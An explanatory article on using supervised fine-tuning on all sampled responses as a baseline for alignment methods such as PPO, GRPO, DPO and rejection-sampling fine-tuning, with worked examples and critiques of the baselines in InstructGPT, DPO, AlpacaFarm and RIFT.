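# Supervised fine-tuning on all samples as a baseline for comparing alignment methods

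## What it means to fine-tune on all samples, and what the baseline measures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on pairs of prompts and responses, which makes the model more likely to give those responses to those prompts. Developers use it to turn a base model (the model before this training) into an assistant that answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Researchers also use it as a baseline, and usually report how far a new method of aligning a model with what people want beats "SFT". Many of these methods start from a large collection of model outputs, each with a score. Full-data SFT ignores the scores and fine-tunes on the whole collection, which is the simplest way to use it. Comparing a method with full-data SFT can separate what the method adds from what the model would have learned from the outputs alone.

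A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define the standard SFT loss as the average negative log-probability of the training responses. For a training set of $N$ pairs that is

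$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x_i, y_{i,<k})$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the response paired with it, and $\pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x_i, y_{i,<k})$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the response's $k$-th token after everything that came before it. Lowering this loss means raising the probability of the responses in the training set. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. In fine-tuning, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, developers mask the prompt tokens, so the model learns to write answers and doesn't learn to predict users' questions. No term in the loss depends on whether $y_i$ is any good.

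### Rewards, the sample pool and the methods that use them

A reward is a number that scores a response. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a verifier, a program that marks an answer correct or incorrect. For open-ended requests, it more often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would judge a response. The sample pool is the full set of prompt, response and reward triples available to the methods under comparison. The behaviour policy is whatever wrote the responses, which may be the base model, a stronger model, people, or a mixture. A rollout is a single complete response sampled from a model.

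Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well under a reward that stands in for human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked outputs from the models, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current model, makes those that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely, and clips each update so that one batch cannot change the model much.

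PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each one's score with the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the 2023 paper of the same name by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, using a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a frozen reference model.

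### Four training sets under one name

Suppose the prompt is "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes. What is its average speed?" A model samples four responses, and a reward model scores them. Response A gives 80 km/h with clear working, B gives 80 km/h with no working, C wrongly converts 2 hours 15 minutes to 2.15 hours and gives 83.7 km/h, and D ignores the 15 minutes and gives 90 km/h. People also compare the responses in pairs and prefer A to B and C to D. A teacher separately writes a solution, E, which nobody scores.

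| Response | Reward | Demonstration SFT | Full-data SFT | Preferred-response SFT | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | 0.1 | no | yes | no | no |
| E | none | yes | no | no | no |

Papers call all four of these "SFT". Demonstration SFT, also called behaviour cloning, uses none of the sampled responses. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, notes that the data come from either human experts or other language models. The first stage of InstructGPT was demonstration SFT.

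Preferred-response SFT trains on the winner of each pair. Rafailov and colleagues use it to build a reference model when the model that produced the pairs isn't available. Selecting winners filters the responses only loosely. Response C is wrong and scores below B, but it enters the training set because it happened to be paired with a worse response. B is correct but is left out because it was paired with a better one.

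Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples responses from a model, selects some of them using a verifier or reward model, and fine-tunes on those. Filtered SFT is the broader term for SFT on only the responses in a pool whose reward meets a threshold or rank cutoff, and it includes preferred-response SFT.

Depending on the selection rule, filtering responses can also filter out prompts, and it will tend to remove the hard ones. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with five prompts and four scored completions for each. Full-data SFT would train on all twenty completions. Keeping the best completion for each prompt leaves five, with rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best completions overall also leaves five, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best completion scored only 0.6.

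Results can differ sharply between these sets. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) ran SFT separately on demonstrations and on preferred responses in the same experiment. Training on demonstrations gave promising scores under an independent reward model, while training on preferred responses gave negligible improvement. Reporting only one of these results as "SFT" would have given readers a quite different idea of how hard SFT is to beat. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on several datasets with one GRPO run on mathematics problems. One dataset had a single correct rollout per prompt (about 15,000 examples), one matched the number of correct rollouts that GRPO saw (about 39,000), and one matched all of GRPO's rollouts, which added about 98,000 incorrect ones. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, SFT on the first dataset did clearly worse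 than reinforcement learning, but SFT on the last, which is the closest to full-data SFT, matched it.

### One loss, different weights

Most of the methods above fit a common form. Write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

with one weight $w_i$ for each sample. Full-data SFT sets every weight to one, and other methods let the reward decide. *DeepSeekMath* sets out SFT, RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in this way, as one gradient with different coefficients, and Yu and colleagues write a similar general loss with a weight per sample and another per token. For the four responses to the train problem the weights come out as follows.

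| Response | Reward | Full-data SFT | Filtered SFT, threshold 0.6 | Exponential weight, β = 0.5 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 6.05 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 4.06 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 2.23 | −0.41 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.40 |

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several such objectives for pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Their standard objective is the log-likelihood of every document. Their filtered objective is the same, except that it is zero for documents whose average reward falls below a threshold. In practice, they discarded those documents and made several passes over the rest to keep the number of training tokens fixed.

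Korbak and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the log-likelihood by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how much the reward matters. With $\beta = 0.5$, response A counts about five times as much as D. As $\beta$ increases, the weights all approach one, which is full-data SFT again, and as it falls towards zero, almost all the weight goes to the response with the highest reward, which is close to a strict filter.

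Signed weights change the training because they can also push the model away from a response. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that in the policy gradient, the update rule that underlies PPO and GRPO, a positive scalar makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO computes the scalar by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the train problem, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, which gives the last column of the table.

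DPO's weights depend on the pair and on the model's current state. The winner's weight is $+\beta s$ and the loser's is $-\beta s$, where $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference model and $s$ is a number between zero and one that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. At the first step, the model and the reference are the same, so $s$ is one half. DPO would begin by pushing up response C, which won its pair, while GRPO pushes it down. RIFT, a simpler signed scheme in Yu and colleagues' survey, gives every correct reasoning trace the same positive reward and every incorrect one the same negative reward.

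*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient in which every reward is one and the baseline, the expected score subtracted from the reward, is zero. SFT therefore gives an answer the model has already mastered the same weight as one it has never managed. Under GRPO, if all the responses to a prompt are correct, each response's reward equals the group's mean, so all the weights are zero and the prompt drops out of the update, whereas RFT would keep training on all of those responses.

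"SFT" can reasonably refer to training on only some of the samples, so a weight of one means little unless we know which samples it applies to. *DeepSeekMath* gives SFT a coefficient of one, but on data that people have already selected, and its list of methods doesn't include equal-weight training on everything a model sampled. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored samples, uses "SFT" for an objective that removes all responses with negative reward and weights the rest by their reward. It treats SFT "in the usual sense" as the special case in which all the positive rewards equal one, which still excludes the responses with negative reward.

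The methods also differ in more than how they weight samples. PPO and GRPO train on-policy, drawing new rollouts from the model as it changes, while SFT usually trains on a fixed set of samples.

### What each difference measures

Suppose an experiment has four arms that share a base model, a sample pool and a test: the base model itself, full-data SFT, filtered SFT and some new method. Call their scores $B$, $F$, $S$ and $M$. Then

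$$M - B = (F - B) + (S - F) + (M - S)$$

$F - B$ is the effect of exposure to the data. It covers everything the model learns from the responses without being told which are good, including their format, usual length, subject matter, and the competence of whoever wrote them. If a stronger model produced the pool, this term can be large, because even that model's mediocre responses may be better than what the base model writes. If the base model produced the pool, the term should be small, because training a model with equal weights on its own fresh samples gives an average gradient of zero.

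$S - F$ is the net effect of filtering, which raises the average quality of the responses but also discards data. The net effect can be negative, and separating the two effects requires a comparison with a random subset of the same size. $M - S$ is what the new method adds beyond selection, whether through negative weights, finer weights, fresh samples or something else.

Here are three invented sets of results, in per cent correct on some benchmark.

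| Invented case | Base model | Full-data SFT | Filtered SFT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 52 | 55 | 57 |
| Second | 40 | 41 | 44 | 57 |
| Third | 40 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

A paper that reports only the base model and the new method would show the same 17-point gain in both cases, so readers could not tell them apart. In the first case, 12 of those points come from exposure, 3 from filtering and 2 from the method. Anyone with the same pool could have achieved most of that gain through ordinary fine-tuning, without using a reward. In the second case, exposure contributes 1 point and the method 13, so crediting the gain to the method is roughly fair.

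The third case shows why filtered SFT alone isn't a sufficient baseline. Filtering removes useful data and lowers the score by 3 points, so the method beats filtered SFT by 8 points but full-data SFT by only 5. Demonstration SFT would confound the comparison in a different way, because it uses data from outside the pool. If it scored 45, the method's 12-point lead would reflect both the method and the difference between the two datasets.

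Small differences can also arise by chance. If each score has a standard error of one point and the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the method's 2-point gain in the first case could easily be luck.

Papers sometimes switch baselines between results. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained models on correct reasoning traces only, on incorrect traces only, and on a mixture of both. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reports that its method improves average performance by 2.14% over training on the mixture, and performance outside the training domain by 5.51% over training on correct traces only. Besides coming from different tests, the two figures measure different contributions, because the first baseline uses unfiltered data and the second uses filtered data.

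The last bracket, $M - S$, can combine the effects of several changes. *DeepSeekMath* partly separated them by comparing RFT with an online version of RFT. Both give correct answers a weight of one and incorrect answers a weight of zero, but RFT samples from the initial model and online RFT samples from the model as it trains. The two performed similarly at first, but online RFT later pulled clearly ahead, so fresh samples produced a gain of their own. GRPO then beat online RFT, which the paper attributes to GRPO's finer, signed weights. But GRPO also took its rewards from a reward model, while online RFT used a rule that checks the answer, so the two differed in both weights and reward source. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared more closely matched methods. Its RFT shares GRPO's prompts, group size, batch size, optimiser and penalty for drifting from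 the pretrained model. The two still differ in that RFT discards failed rollouts, while GRPO gives them lower weight, and RFT uses a supervised update, while GRPO uses a policy gradient.

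## What published alignment papers used as their SFT baseline

The experiments for InstructGPT, DPO, AlpacaFarm (a simulator for research on human feedback), and RIFT (a signed-reward method) all included an SFT baseline, but none included full-data SFT. These four are influential or recent examples, not a survey, so they can't show how common each kind of baseline is.

### Demonstrations as the baseline

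Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model only on the contractors' demonstrations. They also collected rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, or between 130,000 and 300,000 outputs in total, but they used these for the reward model and didn't try full-data SFT on them.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, so the rankings and PPO together improved on demonstrations. The comparison doesn't measure how much of that improvement a model could have got by imitating the ranked outputs without regard to rank. It would probably have got little, because most of those outputs came from the team's own supervised models. Copying them would mostly have taught GPT-3 what it had already learned from the demonstrations.

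The reward model influenced the SFT baseline, because the team chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score on validation prompts. They trained for 16 epochs (passes over the data). The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, but they didn't select by loss because longer training still improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. They also searched over five to seven learning rates, depending on the size of the model. This tuning makes the baseline harder to beat, which is to the paper's credit, but the result isn't SFT without a reward. A team with no reward model might well have stopped much earlier and had a weaker baseline.

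PPO also started from a different supervised model. The team trained it for two epochs on the demonstrations and mixed in 10% pretraining data, which they found helped PPO. The gap between "SFT" and "PPO" therefore also includes the effect of starting from a different model.

The same paper gives an idea of how much the choice of SFT data matters. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. They again picked the checkpoint by reward-model score. Contractors preferred the FLAN model to the demonstration SFT model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. These rates are 20 to 23 points below an even split, a gap about as large as the gain from PPO, even though all three models are "SFT". The choice of dataset would have mattered less to the headline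 result, since InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time, only about five points more than its win rate against the demonstration model.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a form of filtered SFT that fine-tunes on model outputs labellers rated 7 out of 7. Many people took text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model, but Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *AlpacaFarm* that only its successor in the series, text-davinci-003, used PPO. They add that this news led some people to question the importance of reinforcement learning, since text-davinci-002 already worked very well.

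### Preferred responses as the baseline

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two supervised baselines, SFT and Preferred-FT. The training data for both changed with the task.

| Task | SFT | Preferred-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews | the SFT model, fine-tuned further on preferred completions |
| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J, fine-tuned on summaries written by people | the SFT model, fine-tuned further on preferred summaries |
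| Dialogue | none available | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on preferred responses, which then serves as the SFT model |

For summarisation, DPO and Preferred-FT started from the same model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on SFT. This is a fairly clean test of $M - S$, the gain over filtered SFT, because DPO adds the rejected summary and a loss that contrasts it with the preferred one. However, an earlier team had collected the preferences on outputs from a similar SFT model, not this one.

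DPO's lead over the plain SFT model depends on the judge. Rafailov and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to compare several models' summaries with PPO's. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time and the SFT model's over PPO's 43% of the time. GPT-4, when prompted to consider conciseness, chose them 54% and 32% of the time. DPO's lead over SFT is thus 15 points with human judges and 22 with GPT-4, mostly because GPT-4 chose the SFT model's summaries less often than people did.

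The dialogue experiment has a bigger gap in its baselines. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large language model. Preferred-FT trained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, and no baseline trained on both. Pythia-2.8B is a small base model with no instruction training, so training on all the responses, including the rejected ones, could have taught it most of what it needed to know about being an assistant. Comparing DPO with Preferred-FT still measures what DPO adds to filtered SFT, but we can't tell from this experiment whether training only on the preferred responses helped.

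### AlpacaFarm and the trouble with a weak filter

AlpacaFarm has the widest range of baselines among the older papers. Dubois and colleagues prompted commercial language models to imitate crowdworkers, so that researchers could test methods cheaply, and then repeated the main experiments with real crowdworkers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations to produce "SFT 10k", the model from which every method started. They then sampled two responses from it for each of 10,000 new instructions and had annotators pick the better one. The table shows the percentage of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred each model's answer to text-davinci-003's. The training feedback and the judges are both simulated in the left column and both human in the right column.

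| Model | Training data | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | pretraining only | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| SFT 10k | 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| SFT 52k | all 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Binary FeedME | preferred response from each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Binary reward conditioning | both responses, each with a label | 32.4 | not run |
| Expert iteration | best of many samples, by reward model | 41.9 | 45.7 |
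| DPO | both responses, contrasted | 46.8 | not run |
| PPO | fresh samples, scored by reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |

Demonstrations account for most of the improvement. When humans gave the feedback and judged the outputs, PPO scored 49 points higher than LLaMA, and SFT on 10,000 demonstrations accounted for 38 of those points. Adding another 42,000 demonstrations did little. Simulated judges slightly preferred SFT 52k and human judges slightly preferred SFT 10k, but each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference is convincing. SFT 52k is still a useful control because it saw the 20,000 extra instructions that PPO saw and SFT 10k didn't, and it was also given answers to them. PPO still beat it by 14 points with human judges.

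Binary FeedME, which is preferred-response SFT, produced no gain in simulation and a six-point loss in human evaluation. Rafailov and colleagues found much the same with Preferred-FT on summaries. The likely reason is that choosing the better of two samples is a very weak filter, so FeedME trained the model on outputs of its own that were only slightly better than average. If all of a model's possible responses to a prompt are ranked by quality and the judge is never wrong, the winner of a random pair falls at the 67th percentile on average, compared with the 94th for the best of 16. AlpacaFarm flips a quarter of its simulated preferences to imitate human inconsistency, which lowers the average winner of a pair to the 58th percentile even if the judges are otherwise perfect.

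Expert iteration filters more strictly than FeedME. It samples many responses to new instructions and fine-tunes on the one that the reward model scores highest, which makes it a form of RFT. It beat FeedME by five points in simulation and eight with human annotators. The stricter filter may explain this, but so may the new instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. PPO led FeedME by 17 points and expert iteration by nine, so a paper that used only FeedME as its filtered baseline would have made PPO's advantage over filtered SFT look much larger.

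DPO and FeedME offer the closest comparison of offline preference optimisation (training on a fixed set of preferences without sampling anything new) with SFT. Both started from SFT 10k and used the same 10,000 simulated comparisons, but DPO scored ten points higher. The only extra information DPO had was the text of the losing responses, so in this setting a model learned much more from the contrast between two mediocre answers than from imitating the better one.

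Binary reward conditioning comes closest to full-data SFT. It fine-tunes on all 20,000 responses with the ordinary loss and differs only in putting a token before each one to mark it as preferred or not. At test time, the user supplies the "preferred" token. The method scored four points below SFT 10k in simulation, and the team dropped it from the human experiment. Full-data SFT would probably have scored a little higher, close to SFT 10k's 36.7, since the responses came from SFT 10k itself. That run would have taken little compute and shown whether the extra fine-tuning did any harm by itself. FeedME's six-point drop with human judges suggests that it might have.

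Two other results make the SFT scores harder to interpret. SFT 10k's answers averaged 278 characters, and PPO more than doubled their length. Human annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, so some of PPO's lead may come from its longer answers. With human judges, PPO trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated preferences won 43% of the time, no better than SFT's 44%, while PPO trained on human preferences won 55%.

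Other researchers have proposed filtered SFT as a method rather than a baseline. *RAFT* (2023), short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, describes its procedure as learning repeatedly from the best of $K$ samples. Dubois and colleagues ran a single round of much the same procedure. RAFT keeps sampling separate from fine-tuning, which uses less memory than PPO and lets developers inspect the selected responses for signs that the model is exploiting flaws in the reward model. Later researchers have treated it as a serious rival to GRPO. So when a paper claims that a method "beats SFT", filtered SFT could be either the method that won or the baseline it beat.

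### RIFT: three methods and three training sets

The selling point of RIFT (Reward-Informed Fine-Tuning) is that it uses every sample, so full-data SFT would seem a natural baseline. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each base model write eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, which gave 24,000 solutions per model. They gave correct solutions a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −0.2. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

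| Method | Training data | Examples | Learning rate | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 0 | none | 22.5 |
| SFT | reference solutions from MATH | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 24.3 |
| RFT | correct samples | 15,941 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 25.6 |
| RIFT | all samples, with signed rewards | 24,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 37.0 |

SFT here is demonstration SFT. No model was trained on all 24,000 samples with equal weight, so $F$ is missing, and we can't tell how much of RFT's 3-point gain over the base model came from exposure to the samples and how much from filtering them. RIFT's 12.7-point lead over "SFT" is even harder to interpret, since the two share no training examples.

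RIFT's 11.4-point lead over RFT looks like a cleaner measure of what the incorrect samples add, but other differences in training might also have affected the scores. RIFT's learning rate was a fifth of RFT's. All the models trained for three epochs in batches of 64, so RIFT made about 1,125 updates, RFT about 750 and SFT about 140. The team also used one software library for RIFT and another for the baselines. The SFT score may be sensitive to such details, since DFT, a variant that trains on the same 3,000 reference solutions but scales each token's loss by the token's probability, reached 33.1.

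It isn't clear that the incorrect samples did much at all. A plain negative weight on a log-probability makes training unstable, so RIFT's loss for incorrect samples uses the probability itself. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This factor is tiny for a whole solution. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 300-token solution has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the penalty on it is almost zero. The published formula uses the probability of the whole response. The team's code may instead apply the factor token by token, which would keep a real penalty. If it doesn't, RIFT is close to RFT with a lower learning rate.

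In one check, Liu and colleagues changed the reward for incorrect samples from −0.2 to −0.5 and −0.8, and the average over three runs stayed between 36.8 and 37.5. They take this as evidence that RIFT is robust, but the same thing would happen if the incorrect samples hardly mattered. A run with that reward set to zero would have settled the question, because it would be RFT with RIFT's learning rate and software.

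The 11.4-point lead is also an outlier. The team tested three base models on two datasets, MATH and NuminaMath, and RIFT's lead over RFT in the other five combinations was between 1.8 and 3.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that RFT needs a stronger base model to supply enough good samples. But the same 1.5B model reached 35.9 with RFT on NuminaMath, where it had produced only 11,235 correct samples, so a shortage of correct samples can't fully explain the lead. They also suggest that RIFT helps most when a problem has both correct and incorrect solutions in the pool. On MATH, the lead does shrink as the share of such problems falls. But two of the six combinations have similar shares, 85% and 87%, and their leads were 11.4 and 3.9 points. It seems more likely that something went wrong with the RFT run on MATH.

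The base models solved far more problems when generating the pool than when evaluated, which matters for interpreting the full-data SFT results. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 66% of MATH training problems when generating the pool, but only 36% of MATH test problems in evaluation. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 85% and 42%. The models may have seen the training problems during pretraining, and the sampling settings differed slightly, but these gaps are very large. The evaluation may also have used a different prompt or failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, a model could gain many points by learning to answer in the right form, and imitating all 24,000 samples might teach it that as well as RIFT does. A base model should learn little from its own samples if it behaves the same way during generation and evaluation, but here it apparently didn't.

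The paper's largest reported gain over RFT is almost certainly an error. Besides average accuracy over eight attempts, Liu and colleagues report how often at least one of the eight is correct. On this measure, they give RIFT a lead of 19.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, compared with 1.4 to 2.7 points in the five other combinations of model and training data. All eight numbers in the RFT row used for the 19.1-point lead, including the average, are identical to the average-accuracy results for RFT with a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. In that row, RFT solves 5.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, which is impossible because this figure can't be lower than its accuracy per attempt, 8.8%. The second version of the paper keeps the row and repeats it in a new table.

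The DPO baseline is unusual too. The team paired the model's solutions with the dataset's reference solutions and preferred the model's solution whenever it was correct, so the rejected solution in those pairs was also correct. If each sample formed one pair, about two thirds of the 1.5B model's DPO pairs on MATH would train it away from a correct solution. DPO still averaged 31.0, well above SFT. Most problems had both correct and incorrect samples, and pairing these from the same pool would have been a fairer test of DPO against RFT and RIFT.

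"SFT" can leave a model worse than no further training. The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that already writes long chains of reasoning and checks its own work. It averaged 43.0 before further training. SFT on MATH's reference solutions, which have none of this reflection, cut the average to 21.3. RFT scored 37.9, DPO 42.8 and RIFT 44.0, so RIFT beat "SFT" by almost 23 points but the original model by only one. Full-data SFT on the model's own samples would have been a more informative baseline because it would have kept the model's style of reasoning.

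Liu and colleagues also tested RIFT on general preferences, using Llama-3.2-3B and the UltraFeedback dataset. RIFT averaged 33.2 over three benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for DPO and 28.0 for the base model. This experiment has no supervised baseline. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 12% on the instruction-following benchmark before training and about 18% after either method, and supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses might have produced much of that gain.

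### Recent papers with filtered baselines

In some recent papers, the data is filtered before the stage called SFT. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues transfer reasoning ability from a strong teacher model to a smaller student in two stages. The first is SFT on the teacher's correct reasoning traces, and the second trains on correct and incorrect traces together with a new loss. Comparing the two stages shows what the incorrect traces and the new loss add to a student already trained on the correct ones, but not whether the student needed the filter. That is worth checking, because a strong teacher's failed attempt may still contain a lot of sound reasoning, and in Hou and colleagues' experiment SFT did best with the incorrect rollouts left in.

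In *NFT*, Chen et al. (2026) trained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, using all the models' generations. They explicitly named rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers, as one of their supervised baselines. NFT improved significantly on this baseline, so that gain is over filtered SFT. It also matched or beat GRPO.

The choice of baseline affects claims about efficiency as well as accuracy. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weak model to find the steps in a solution where a stronger model has a real advantage, then fine-tunes the stronger model on just those steps. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 28.1% across seven benchmarks, with 90% less time, 80% fewer sampled problems and 99% fewer training tokens. The saving in sampled problems implies that the baseline also samples its training data. If that baseline is RFT,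 some of the saving comes from not having to filter. Neither LightReasoner nor full-data SFT needs ground-truth labels, so full-data SFT is the natural baseline for a method of this kind.

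## What theory predicts for full-data and filtered training

Most of the papers above left out full-data SFT, but theory gives a fair idea of how it would have scored. Its score would depend mainly on who wrote the training samples, though ordinary choices about sampling and training can also matter a good deal.

### The two optima

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited samples, the full-data SFT loss for a prompt becomes

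$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

$H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the behaviour policy, which training can't change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi_\theta)$ over responses drawn from $\mu$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so a model with enough capacity minimises the loss by reproducing the behaviour policy, including its mistakes.

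Filtering changes the target. Let $p$ be the prompt's pass rate, the probability that a response from $\mu$ passes the filter. Filtered SFT has its optimum at the behaviour policy conditioned on passing:

$$\mu^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{p} \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Filtering makes every passing response more likely by the same factor, $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+ \| \mu)$ is $\log(1/p)$. This is 2.30 nats for a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.105 nats for a pass rate of 0.9. Filtered SFT therefore requires a big change on hard prompts and a very small one on easy prompts.

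Suppose the behaviour policy writes the four responses to the train problem with the following probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Full-data optimum | Filtered optimum, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The filtered model gives A twice as often as B because the behaviour policy did, not because A has the higher reward. These averages also assume that the test samples from the model. If the test instead takes the model's most likely answer, a full-data model can score much higher than the pool's average. For example, if 40% of the pool's answers are right and the errors are scattered over many different answers, the most likely answer is the right one.

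Filtered SFT and reinforcement learning can share a target, $\mu^+$. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that among all distributions that always earn a pass-or-fail reward, $\mu^+$ is the closest to $\mu$ in KL divergence. It also proves that policy gradient converges to the closest fully rewarded policy that the model can represent, as long as the set of representable policies is convex. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, but the idealised result suggests that when a model writes its own pool, the gap between reinforcement learning and filtered SFT ($M - S$) comes from limited data, limited capacity or the path training takes, rather than from different targets. In a toy task built on handwritten digits, SFT on the fully accurate labelling closest to the original model preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning did.

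Filtered data can still contain wrong answers, especially on hard prompts. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, 99% of the accepted answers are correct on a prompt where the model is right 90% of the time, but only 53% are correct on a prompt where it is right 10% of the time. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) studied this by repeatedly fine-tuning a code model on its own accepted programs. With the number of training samples held fixed, wrongly accepted programs caused almost all the harm, and the verifier could reject three quarters of the correct ones without hurting the model if enough remained. The optimum explains this result, because rejecting correct programs at random leaves $\mu^+$ unchanged, while accepting wrong ones puts them into the target.

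### When full-data SFT should change nothing

If the model being trained also wrote the pool, $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same at the start and the KL divergence is already zero. The expected gradient is then zero as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

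Individual batches still move the model in random directions, but once it has drifted, training on the original samples tends to move it back. In this setting, full-data SFT is a null control. If its score changes by several points, something other than the reward caused the change and is probably affecting filtered SFT and the new method too.

We can see what breaks the null result by rewriting the gradient for an arbitrary pool as an average over the model's own samples:

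$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient with a reward of $\mu/\pi_\theta$. Full-data SFT therefore has an implicit reward even though no one scored the responses, and it favours responses that are more common in the pool than in the model's own output. *On the Generalization of SFT*, which introduced DFT, attributes SFT's poor generalisation to this implicit reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write it as $1/\pi_\theta$ for a single reference response, which grows without limit as the model's probability of producing that response approaches zero. When the pool consists of the model's own fresh samples, the implicit reward is one for every response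 and has no effect.

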